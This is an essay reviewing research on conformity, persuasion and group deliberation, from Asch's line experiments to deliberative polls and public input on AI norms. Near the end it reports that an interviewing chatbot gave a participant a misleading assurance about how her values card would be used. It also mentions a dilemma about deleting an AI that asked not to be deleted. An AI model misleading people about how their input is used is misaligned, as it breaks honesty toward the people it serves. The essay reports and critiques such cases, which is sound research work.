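Suppose Ruth switches to firm rules after her group discussion. She may want to fit in, she may suspect that six sensible people have noticed something she missed, or the retired teacher's point about timetables may have convinced her. The first two would be conformity. Researchers can tell the three cases apart by varying what she hears and who sees her answer.

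| Why Ruth switched | Her answer on a secret ballot | If she had heard only how many favoured rules | If she had heard only the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fit in | Find out what draws the boy | Switches, but only aloud | Doesn't switch |
| Trust in the majority | Firm rules | Switches | Doesn't switch |
| The teacher's reason | Firm rules | Doesn't switch | Switches |

A secret ballot exposes people who only wanted to fit in, but it can't separate trust in the majority from persuasion.

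### From lines to moral dilemmas

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. Each participant sat among actors, and when the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it about a third of the time. Most of those who conformed told Asch afterwards that they thought they had misunderstood what they saw or hadn't wanted to be out of step.

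In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern. When the actors gave a wrong answer, participants gave it too 33% of the time, or 25% of the time if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On average, the share of participants who said yes was 38 points higher when all the actors had said yes than when they had all said no. Franzen and Mader think this is strikingly close to the result for lines, but the 38 points combine pressure in both directions. If each direction contributed half, a unanimous group changed the answers of about 19% of participants.

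In 2013, Kundu and Cummins applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists 33 students as participants. Some judged the dilemmas privately, and others judged them among actors. *Moral conformity in a digital world* reports that participants' judgments moved towards the actors', whether the actors approved of immoral acts or condemned acceptable ones.

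Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a larger version with 120 adults on Zoom. Participants answered aloud, either alone or after four actors who all gave the less popular answer. Answers moved toward the actors' in all eight test dilemmas, by about 14 percentage points on average, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. Nobody who answered alone approved of killing a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, but 15% did after hearing the actors approve.

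When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas after a week, people reversed their answers to a very similar surgeon dilemma less often than to any other. So people can answer a moral question very consistently over time and still go along with a group. But both moral experiments compared people who answered alone with people who answered in company, so they don't show whether anyone's private opinion changed.

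### Opinions with and without reasons

In 2017, researchers at Duke University reported an online experiment in which 592 people made moral judgments with no group present. Participants read about either a family that eats its dead dog or passengers who sacrifice an injured man to save a sinking lifeboat, then rated how condemnable the act was from 0 to 10. Before rating it, some read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had condemned the act, while others read that the same number had found it acceptable. The average rating was about 1.3 points higher among those who read that others had condemned it.

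In a second experiment, with about 1,000 people, the researchers showed a typical comment alongside the number. Some comments were emotional, such as "Those barbaric passengers committed a horrible murder!" Others appealed to a principle, such as that it is never acceptable to take a life, or to a consequence. The table shows how far ratings moved, on average, towards the earlier participants' view, compared with the ratings of people who read nothing about that view. The figures for the number alone come from the first experiment, so comparisons with that row are rough.

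| What participants read | Dog | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| The number and an emotional comment | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| The number and a reason | 1.09 | 0.86 |

The number of people was the same whether the comment was emotional or reasoned, so participants were not simply following the crowd. Perhaps an angry comment made the earlier participants seem less trustworthy. The researchers call all of these shifts in opinion conformity, but someone who accepts the point about taking a life has been persuaded. To measure how much the number added, the researchers would have needed another group who read the reason without the number.

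Everyone in these experiments answered alone at a screen, with nobody to impress, so the influence was probably informational. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory also found that people online moved towards others' ratings of moral dilemmas. Their 363 participants rated each decision before and after seeing what others thought. Yu and Chen showed, using ratings of faces, that regression to the mean can look like conformity in this kind of design.

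However, people do seem to conform more on moral questions when the others are more present to them, as Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) found in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*. As Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe that study, people conformed when they answered aloud among actors but not when they read the actors' answers on a computer and typed their own. The study had only 97 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one at Duke.

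Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that people often conform on moral questions because they want to be right, but that conforming still makes their judgments unreliable. In the Duke experiment, participants moved towards whichever opinion the researchers happened to show them, so their final ratings depended partly on chance. Conformity can also make a majority look like better evidence than it is. The agreement of Ruth's six opponents would deserve some weight if each had decided on firm rules independently, but if five of them were following the teacher, she has heard only one independent judgment.

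### What people say and what they write down

*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports a study that measured both public and private opinions. The study used a subject that students at Pennsylvania State University felt strongly about: whether the university should have fired its celebrated football coach, Joe Paterno, over his part in a child abuse scandal.

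Each of 34 students joined a group of two to four actors. The student read extracts from an investigation and stated a view aloud. The actors then argued the opposite for at least half an hour. In a secret ballot afterwards, 38% of the students had changed their minds. In a control group of 24, who read the same extracts and a summary of the actors' arguments on their own, only 8% did so.

The researchers also watched recordings to see who had changed their view aloud.

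| | Changed on the secret ballot | Didn't change on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Changed aloud | 33% | 10% |
| Didn't change aloud | 10% | 47% |

The table implies that 43% changed on the ballot, not 38%. The percentages would fit if they covered only 30 of the 34 students. If so, about three students gave in publicly but not privately. About three others changed their minds but didn't say so publicly, including one who told the experimenter he agreed with the group but wouldn't admit it openly. So the number of people who change their public answers can be lower or higher than the number persuaded.

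Mallinson and Hatemi conclude that social pressure had a larger effect than information. Nearly half the students said they had felt pressured or intimidated. But some of the difference may be due to better arguments, because the actors, unlike a written summary, could answer a student's particular objections. The sample was also small, and it included 16 pilot participants whom the researchers had not assigned at random. Without them, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

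Experiments in which groups must agree on a verdict have given conflicting results. In Keshmirian and colleagues' experiments, groups were more willing to break moral rules, but this did not carry over to members' later private judgments. Keshmirian and colleagues attribute this to normative conformity in the paper's highlights, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021).

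In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar describes two studies that used the same sequence of private, group and private judgments, but here the later private judgments did change. The groups moved towards their majority's opinion. They also tended to rate both options in a dilemma as more acceptable and less strongly required than members had when alone. Ruth's group could agree in this way by deciding that firm rules and finding out are both fine, even if nobody had persuaded anybody.

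### Why a narrower spread proves little

Most real discussions have no actors, so researchers have to look for signs of conformity in the answers themselves. People's views became more alike in about 60% of the cases that Luskin and colleagues examined in deliberative polls, but this could happen either because people conformed or because they all heard the same good argument. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal and colleagues therefore ask whether discussion changes people's order from most opposed to most supportive, a change they call opinion mixing.

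Suppose four people rate the homework question from 0 (firm rules) to 10 (find out what draws the boy).

| Person | Before | If everyone moves halfway to the average | If some change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| A neighbour | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| The retired teacher | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| A strict father | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both later columns contain the ratings 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they have the same average, 5, and the same spread by any measure. But in one column everyone has moved towards the middle, while in the other Ruth and the teacher have changed sides.

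Kendall's rank correlation shows the difference. It compares every possible pair of people:

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

Four people make six pairs. When everyone moves halfway to the average, all six pairs keep their order, so the correlation is (6 − 0) ÷ 6, or 1. When Ruth and the teacher change sides, Ruth falls below both the teacher and the neighbour. Four pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so the correlation is lower, at (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33, which indicates more mixing.

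Large surveys have many ties, because thousands of people have only 11 ratings to choose from. Goyal and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's ratings, using the same number before and after. Two people who tie both times therefore count as keeping their order. But if Ruth and the neighbour both start at 7 and Ruth then moves to 8, the random numbers determine who counts as ahead at first. Half the time the pair counts as reversed, although neither person overtook the other.

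### Most of the reordering happened without discussion

Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers held with Meta. One was about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, the other about generative AI. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a control group that only answered the surveys.

| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
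|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that changed order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which the spread grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − correlation) ÷ 2, and it includes pairs whose ties were broken by random numbers. In 2022, about 38% of pairs changed order with deliberation and about 35% without it. More than nine-tenths of the reordering would probably have happened if the researchers had asked the questions twice with no deliberation in between.

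The extra reordering was small but very consistent. Deliberators had the lower correlation on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.64 and 1.83, which are very large by usual standards. These figures measure how consistent the gap was across questions, not how much individuals changed.

People in the control groups were not very consistent either. If answers follow a bell curve, the ordinary correlation of 0.66 in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemma study corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.46, well above the 0.296 here. Many participants had probably never thought about how to moderate a virtual world, so they may have had few settled opinions for deliberation to change.

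The spread of opinion narrowed on almost every question in the control groups, whose members had no discussion group to conform to. Perhaps they answered more carefully the second time, or gave more moderate answers after thinking about the subject. Without a control group, researchers could easily have mistaken this narrowing for conformity. Deliberation had more varied effects. In 2022 it left people further apart on 28 questions, but in 2023 it brought them closer together on most questions.

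### Is the extra reordering a sign of reasoning?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that people reconsidered their positions, but noise would also lower the rank correlation. Participants may have been tired by the time they took the final survey. By a rough calculation, random answers would explain the whole difference if about 15% of participants gave them, on top of any share who did so in the control group. That seems like a lot, but the effect would be the same if everyone answered slightly less consistently. People who had just heard good arguments on both sides might also waver more, as participants did on the hardest choices between kidney patients.

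Inconsistent answers could explain why people with extreme views appeared to soften slightly more after deliberating. The researchers measured softening by how strongly high ratings tended to fall and low ratings to rise, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 2022, the score was 0.591 for people who deliberated and 0.582 for the control group. Completely random answers would score 0.71, so less consistent answers would raise the score even if nobody had become more moderate.

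Deliberation widened the spread of opinions on some questions and narrowed it on others. Noise doesn't easily explain this, so something in the events probably changed people's opinions. Researchers could survey everyone a third time to find out whether the new order was meaningful. If people had reconsidered, those who deliberated should keep their new order at least as well as the control group keeps its own. If they had only answered less steadily, their order should change again.

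Conformity could also change the participants' order, which is a more serious problem for the measure. The four-person example assumes that everyone moves towards the same average, but participants met in small groups with different averages. Suppose Ruth starts at 6 in a group that averages 4, and another participant starts at 5 in a group that averages 8. If each moves halfway to their own group's average, Ruth ends at 5 and the other participant at 6.5, so conformity alone has reversed their order.

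Researchers could check for conformity by comparing only people who were in the same group. If members drifted towards their group's average, they would stay in the same order relative to each other. If different arguments persuaded different people, that order should change. The test would still miss some persuasion, because the order would also stay the same if a good argument moved everyone up two points.

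### What people said in the rooms

Goyal and colleagues also examined what people said in a third online poll, *Shaping Our Future* (2021). Its 617 participants, from 38 American colleges and universities, discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a wealth tax.

GPT-4o recorded whether each of 6,232 statements opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). GPT-4 scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how far the speaker justified the point and how new it was. The researchers then compared these ratings with how far the average opinion in each room had moved on a scale from 0 to 10.

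When one room's statements were a point more supportive of the proposal than another's, its average opinion typically moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal. This association grew by about 0.5 for each extra point on the scale of how much speakers justified what they said. New ideas made no clear difference.

Speakers may have already formed their views from the briefing, in which case the discussion would reflect their change of mind rather than cause it. The researchers therefore separately examined people who said nothing about a proposal, on average about 28% of participants. Their opinions also followed the room's, by 1.19 points, and again more strongly where speakers justified their points. Since everyone had the same briefing and the organisers assigned rooms at random, this makes it more likely that speakers influenced listeners.

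The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that good reasoning caused the change. The justification score measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving but unrepresentative story could score well. People who hear many supportive statements also learn which side is winning. The analysis treats several proposals from the same room as separate cases, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

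### Making it easier to disagree

Deliberative polls have several features that should limit conformity. Participants record a private opinion before they meet, which at least lets researchers see who changed their mind. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, criticise an earlier study whose researchers thought people had strategically shifted their answers to match a majority, because it recorded judgments only after showing people what the majority thought. Answering early may also help people resist pressure, though it could make them stubborn if the answer is public. In Mallinson and Hatemi's experiment, where students had to declare a view aloud, 29% said they felt they had to dig in and defend it.

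Participants also give their final answers in confidence, which removes much of the incentive to please the group. The students who changed their answers only when speaking aloud show why this is useful. However, confidentiality doesn't stop people from trusting the majority. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which answers were anonymous, yet 58% of people under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who judged alone. Organisers therefore have reason to avoid shows of hands as well as keep the final survey private.

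Deliberative polls don't require a joint verdict, so nobody has to give in for the group to finish. The experiments by Keshmirian and Germar suggest that people asked for a verdict may accept one they don't believe, or settle for the least demanding position. But the experiments didn't compare groups that had to agree with groups that didn't, so they can't show how much it helps not to require a joint verdict.

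Random assignment makes people less likely to face the kind of unanimous group that participants faced in most of the experiments with actors. Suppose 40% of the public favour finding out what draws the boy and 60% favour firm rules. In a random group of eight, the chance that Ruth's seven companions all favour rules is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3%. If only 10% of the public shared her view, the chance would be about 48%. Random groups protect a large minority well, but they give much less protection to someone with a rare view, like the woman who alone suspected trouble at school.

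## Where answers can be checked, does deliberation make people more accurate?

Deliberation usually makes people more accurate when one of them can show the others why an answer is right. It is less reliable when people see only each other's answers, or when nobody mentions the fact that would settle the question. Moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, so researchers have used puzzles and estimation tasks to test whether discussion moves people toward right answers rather than wrong ones.

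### When one person can show the others

The Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many choose A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7. The rule allows any letter behind the 4, but a vowel behind the 7 would break it.

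In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 70 to 80% of people solved the puzzle when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10 to 20% working alone. The usual explanation is that someone who understands the puzzle can get the others to see it, for example by asking what would happen if the 7 had an A on the back. But people who know the answer also tend to sound confident, so the others may just follow whoever sounds most confident.

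Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this without groups. They gave 42 students in Paris puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Each student then read another participant's reasoning, with no indication of how confident that person had been. These are the results when the argument contradicted the student's answer.

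| First answer | Argument the student read | Kept the answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | For the wrong answer | 35 | 0 |
| Wrong | For the right answer | 22 | 18 |

Right answers survived more often than wrong ones, as they must for survival to count as evidence. Of the students' 75 initial answers, 47% were right, compared with 61% of the 57 that survived.

A second experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. About 39% of the people who gave that answer switched after reading the argument for yes, and the most confident were as likely to switch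 as the least confident. Trouche and colleagues then altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people with the right answer was persuaded by it. This is much clearer evidence that people respond to the quality of an argument than anything in the replications about incest.

The argument also spread in real groups. Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the Linda puzzle on their own and 63% solved it after discussing it. All 11 groups that contained someone with the right answer adopted it. In five of them, one person convinced the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Many students could then solve similar puzzles by themselves, which they couldn't have done if they had only copied the answer.

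The researchers left out one group that rejected the right answer although a member had found it. Its members understood the proof but argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers or people in civil unions. People can dispute terms much more easily when they argue about whether a boy is "lazy" or a rule is "harsh".

Groups don't always accept the right answer, even when it can be proved. Ten-year-olds with the right answer convinced their group in 14 of 15 cases on two arithmetic puzzles, but in only 8 of 13 on a puzzle about buying and reselling a stamp, where the most confident child often prevailed. Moshman later noted that groups can also be less rational than their members.

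### When people see answers but not reasons

Estimates, such as the length of a border, are harder to prove correct in conversation. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Psychologists call this the wisdom of crowds, and it depends on people making different mistakes.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated each student in a separate cubicle, and asked six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing. They earned money for answers close to the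 truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

Seeing other people's answers made the guesses more alike and the guessers more confident, but it hardly changed the group's overall error. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range of guesses, so an outsider who took the agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

A simple identity links these results. If we measure error as the squared distance from the truth, then

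error of the average guess = average error of individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose Ruth and the father who favours firm rules guess what share of ten-year-olds do their homework without being told, and the true figure is 50%. Ruth says 80% and the father says 40%.

| | Guesses | Average guess | Error of the average | Average individual error | Diversity |
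|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40, 80 | 60 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Both move towards the average | 45, 75 | 60 | 100 | 325 | 225 |
| Only Ruth moves | 40, 60 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When both move towards the average, the group's answer is no better, but the average individual is closer to the truth. Individuals in Zurich must also have become more accurate on average, because their answers became less diverse while the group's error stayed about the same. In another set of estimation games, described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 points out of 100 after people saw others' answers.

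The last row of the table shows how the group's answer can improve too. The father's guess was closer, and he kept it while Ruth moved halfway towards him. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that this tends to happen when everyone has equal influence, because people with better guesses revise them less. They randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, a network where everyone could see one central person, or a control group. More than 1,300 people took part in networks of 40, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017). Average estimates improved in the equal networks and tended to get worse in the centralised ones, where the group followed the central person whether or not that person was right. If the father could see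 Ruth's guess but she couldn't see his, and he moved halfway towards it, the average would rise to 70.

A central person does not always make a group less accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first guesses are spread. For example, when the Zurich students guessed Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, their median guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 2,644. If the others had followed almost any one student, the average would have moved closer to the truth.

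These experiments give some support to the idea that answers which survive are better. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose using people's resistance to others' guesses to improve a group's estimate. But people can hold firm because a question has misled them. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which people saw only a summary of other people's answers. The groups' performance depended heavily on how likely the question was to produce confident wrong answers. The bat-and-ball problem is one such question. A show of hands would mostly spread the wrong answer, "10 cents", but people can learn the right answer from one clear explanation.

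### A few small groups against a large crowd

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to answer eight numerical questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had a minute per question to discuss four of them and agree on answers. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

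The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 groups of students in a laboratory, and the combined answers of four of those groups were more accurate than the first answers of the entire Buenos Aires crowd.

The answers of only one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of first answers from the same number of people. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging several groups cancelled some of their errors. An organiser who wants accurate answers should therefore hold several separate discussions. If Ruth's group were the only one, a persuasive mistake by the retired teacher could decide the result.

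A second try alone helped little. Asking again about the four questions that groups hadn't discussed cut the crowd's error by less than 3%. But people had only 20 seconds for the second try, while groups also had a minute to think about the questions they discussed, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit of discussion.

The groups seem to have done more than average their guesses. Their answers were more accurate than those produced by seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. When asked how they had decided, the laboratory groups gave the highest rating, about 7.7 out of 10, to "we shared arguments and reasoned together". People may like to describe themselves this way, but groups can often reason about a question even when nobody knows the answer. For example, they can estimate how many goals were scored in a tournament by multiplying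 the number of matches by the typical number of goals per match.

### What only one person knows

Discussion can help only if people say what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, more than four in five groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, so that each saw only a few. Those groups had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

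Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Suppose all eight people in Ruth's group know the same three facts in favour of firm rules, and each also knows a different fact in favour of finding out what draws the boy to the computer. Each person then knows more facts in favour of firm rules, even though the group as a whole has eight facts in favour of finding out and only three in favour of rules.

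A fact that everyone knows has eight chances to come up, while a fact that one person knows has only one. If each person has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, the chance that the group hears it is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of people who know it. This is 83% for a shared fact and 20% for an unshared one. On average the group will hear 2.5 facts for firm rules and 1.6 for finding out, and everyone will leave thinking that the discussion confirmed their first reaction. The woman who suspects trouble at school is in a similar position if she alone knows that his old friends have stopped visiting.

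Another problem in real groups is that members often give more weight to facts that others confirm. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Early disagreement helps, apparently even when nobody starts with the right answer, because it gives people a reason to keep looking.

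Groups also do better when they believe there is an answer to find. In 1992 Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave groups a murder mystery with the clues divided among the members. They told some groups that the clues were enough to identify the murderer, and others that they might have to judge who was most likely. About two-thirds of the first groups found the murderer, compared with about a third of the second.

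### Which parts of the homework question can anyone check?

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, which are matters of opinion or taste. In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable.

1. The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
2. It has enough information.
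3. Members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The bat-and-ball problem meets all four conditions. A hidden profile fails the second until people share what they know. The homework question as a whole fails the first, because Ruth and the father have no agreed way to weigh a child's happiness against his arithmetic, but several parts of their dispute come closer to meeting all four.

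| Part of the dispute | What a member could show the others |
|---|---|
| Do children keep up a routine after their parents stop enforcing it? | A good study could settle this, at least for most children |
| Is the boy behind in arithmetic? | His teacher could tell them |
| Has something happened at school? | A member can show that it is possible, and the parent can ask |
| Is Ruth consistent if she opposes rules here but would make a girl practise the piano? | A member can show that her principle conflicts with one of her judgments, but not which she should give up |
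| Will the boy be grateful for firm rules when he is thirty? | Nobody can show this yet |
| How much unhappiness is an hour of arithmetic worth? | No demonstration would settle this |

The results on puzzles and estimates give some reason to trust discussion on the checkable parts of a disagreement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarized despite their members' political biases. If Ruth favours finding out mainly because she thinks routines never last, and a study shows that they usually do, changing her mind would probably be an improvement. But if she and the father agreed on every fact and still disagreed, evidence that groups are good at puzzles would give no reason to prefer the answer their group settled on.

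Philosophers disagree about whether the remaining part has an answer. Arvan argues in *The Dark Side of Morality* that people usually treat moral truths as things to discover, and that this helps to polarize them. He proposes that people instead create moral truths by negotiating compromises. On that view, an agreement between Ruth and the father could help to make an answer right, and there would be no separate answer key to check it against. But people can negotiate terrible compromises, such as one that lets slavery continue in half a country. The murder mystery also suggests that, in practice, people who think they are only looking for something acceptable may stop before they have heard everything the others know.

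### The confident moderate

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied how groups agree on questions where no answer can be proved correct. They analysed answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. In one scenario, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family, and in another, researchers delete an AI program that has asked them not to. People rated how acceptable each action was from 0 to 10, and how sure they were. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating. In Buenos Aires, people also gave a new private rating afterwards.

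Groups agreed more often when the members at the extremes were unsure and the member in the middle was confident. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating, especially when confident. The researchers call these confident moderates "confident grays". Moderates are usually less sure than people with extreme views, but 29% of those who chose exactly 5 rated their confidence at 8 or higher. Perhaps they had thought hard about both sides and could explain each side to the other.

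In groups that reached consensus, the private rating of the person at one extreme moved towards the first rating of the person at the other, so people weren't merely agreeing in order to finish. No such shift occurred in groups that failed to agree, or in a control group of 98 students who rated the scenarios twice without talking. Participants with extreme ratings changed them 46% of the time after discussion and 13% of the time without it. People gave their private ratings only minutes after the discussion, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

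The middle member of a group can hold an extreme view. If a group's ratings are 0, 9 and 10, the middle rating is 9 and the average is 6.3, so a group that follows its middle member becomes more extreme. This helps explain why average ratings became more extreme in 41% of discussions and less extreme in 43%.

The study doesn't show that confident moderates were right. A group split between 0 and 10 on the crying baby can settle on 5, whereas splitting the difference between 5 and 10 cents for the ball gives a wrong answer. Groups that settled on 5 may have wisely recognized that both sides had a point, or they may have just picked a number nobody objected to. The researchers also didn't assign confidence at random, so confident moderates may have differed in other ways, such as being better at listening.

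A moral question with a checkable part would make a better test. Researchers could give groups the homework case and tell one member, chosen at random, that other children are bullying the boy. The groups' agreement would deserve more trust if they usually acted on that fact, even when the member who knew it was hesitant and a confident moderate had already proposed a compromise, and less trust if they usually settled on the compromise.

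## What have experiments in setting norms for AI found about reflection?

In experiments where the public helps set norms for AI, deliberation has changed some views about how chatbots should behave, usually by less than a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants accepted the result when the exercise ended. There is much less evidence about whether the new views last, because researchers have usually taken their final measurement soon after the discussion. The procedures also differ in what they let people revise, which affects how much reflection researchers can detect.

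### Votes on short statements

Experiments based on voting give people the least opportunity to revise their views. *Let the Public Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes one called Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,000 people draft principles for AI on an online platform called Polis. People submitted statements and voted on each other's, and the platform identified those with the broadest support across groups that tend to disagree. These became a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model uses to judge replies during training.

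Klingefjord and colleagues complain that many of the statements were vague, such as that the AI should be fun or that it should always do the right thing. Ruth and the father who favours firm rules could both vote for the second every month and still disagree about the boy's homework.

Another statement was that the AI should not give advice. A voter might agree with it without thinking of its consequences, then change their mind on learning that the chatbot would have to turn away the worried parent.

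### An interview about one hard case

Moral graph elicitation starts with a case instead. Klingefjord and colleagues tried it with 500 Americans.

1. Each participant picked one of three messages to ChatGPT. Besides the parent's message about homework, there was one from a Christian girl considering an abortion and one asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider when replying. If a participant answered with a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan protected, or about a time when the participant had lived by it.
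3. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card", a title with a list of things to pay attention to. The card for igniting curiosity includes moments when a person's eyes light up with interest. Participants could ask for changes.
4. Participants read three stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. They said whether that person had become wiser, meaning roughly that the new value did the old one's job better.
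5. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting map is the moral graph.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers identified the leading values with PageRank, a method originally used to rank web pages in search results. If some people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and others judge a third value wiser than curiosity, both judgments raise the third value's score.

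The researchers tried to separate wisdom from popularity. In the abortion case, they looked for the value that came up most often among participants who had had an abortion or considered one. As they added more participants' judgments, that value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted votes. PageRank picked out a value that a popularity count would have missed, though this is only one value in one case, and experience of a decision doesn't guarantee wisdom about it.

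The interview can also get people to think beyond their first reaction. One participant first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion then because she was more concerned about herself, and that she had since matured in her faith.

The chatbot then wrote a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected to encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's conversations with her. She agreed again, "but only with fellow Christians". The assurance was misleading, because the researchers were building a shared graph to guide a model's replies to everyone. If they had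 explained this and asked her again, she might have rejected the card, and that would not have made her inconsistent.

### Fair on the day

Afterwards, the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. They report that 89% considered their value's position fair. In an appendix, however, they describe the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That would be a much stronger result, because a participant could think the procedure had treated their value fairly and still prefer that value to the winner.

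People gave their verdict on the graph once, at the end of a process that typically took 15 minutes, and Klingefjord and colleagues do not report asking them to repeat their judgments about wisdom. Someone who found the graph fair at the time might find it unfair after a week of arguing about it with family, or might forget why curiosity was considered better.

Klingefjord and colleagues already worried that the stories could be too persuasive, and the way the stories were written is a particular reason to ask participants again. In each one, GPT-4 named something that both values were really about and then explained what the new value had clarified. A participant who read the homework story therefore read an argument for curiosity but none for discipline.

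Researchers could reverse some of the stories to test how much they swayed people. Half the participants would read about a parent who started with curiosity and found that a regular homework hour gave the boy the skills to pursue what interested him. If most readers of each version thought the parent had become wiser, the storytelling would explain the votes better than the values do. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started, but this is reassuring only if participants had a fair chance to vote for arrows in both directions.

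Many of the arrows also rest on few votes. If 500 people judged three stories each, they gave 1,500 answers, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. If each voter had a one-in-five chance of answering differently next time, roughly the rate for the hard kidney pairs, an arrow that won by nine votes to six would lose its majority about 27% of the time, even if nobody had learned anything in between. A second round of voting would show which arrows were stable enough to train a model on.

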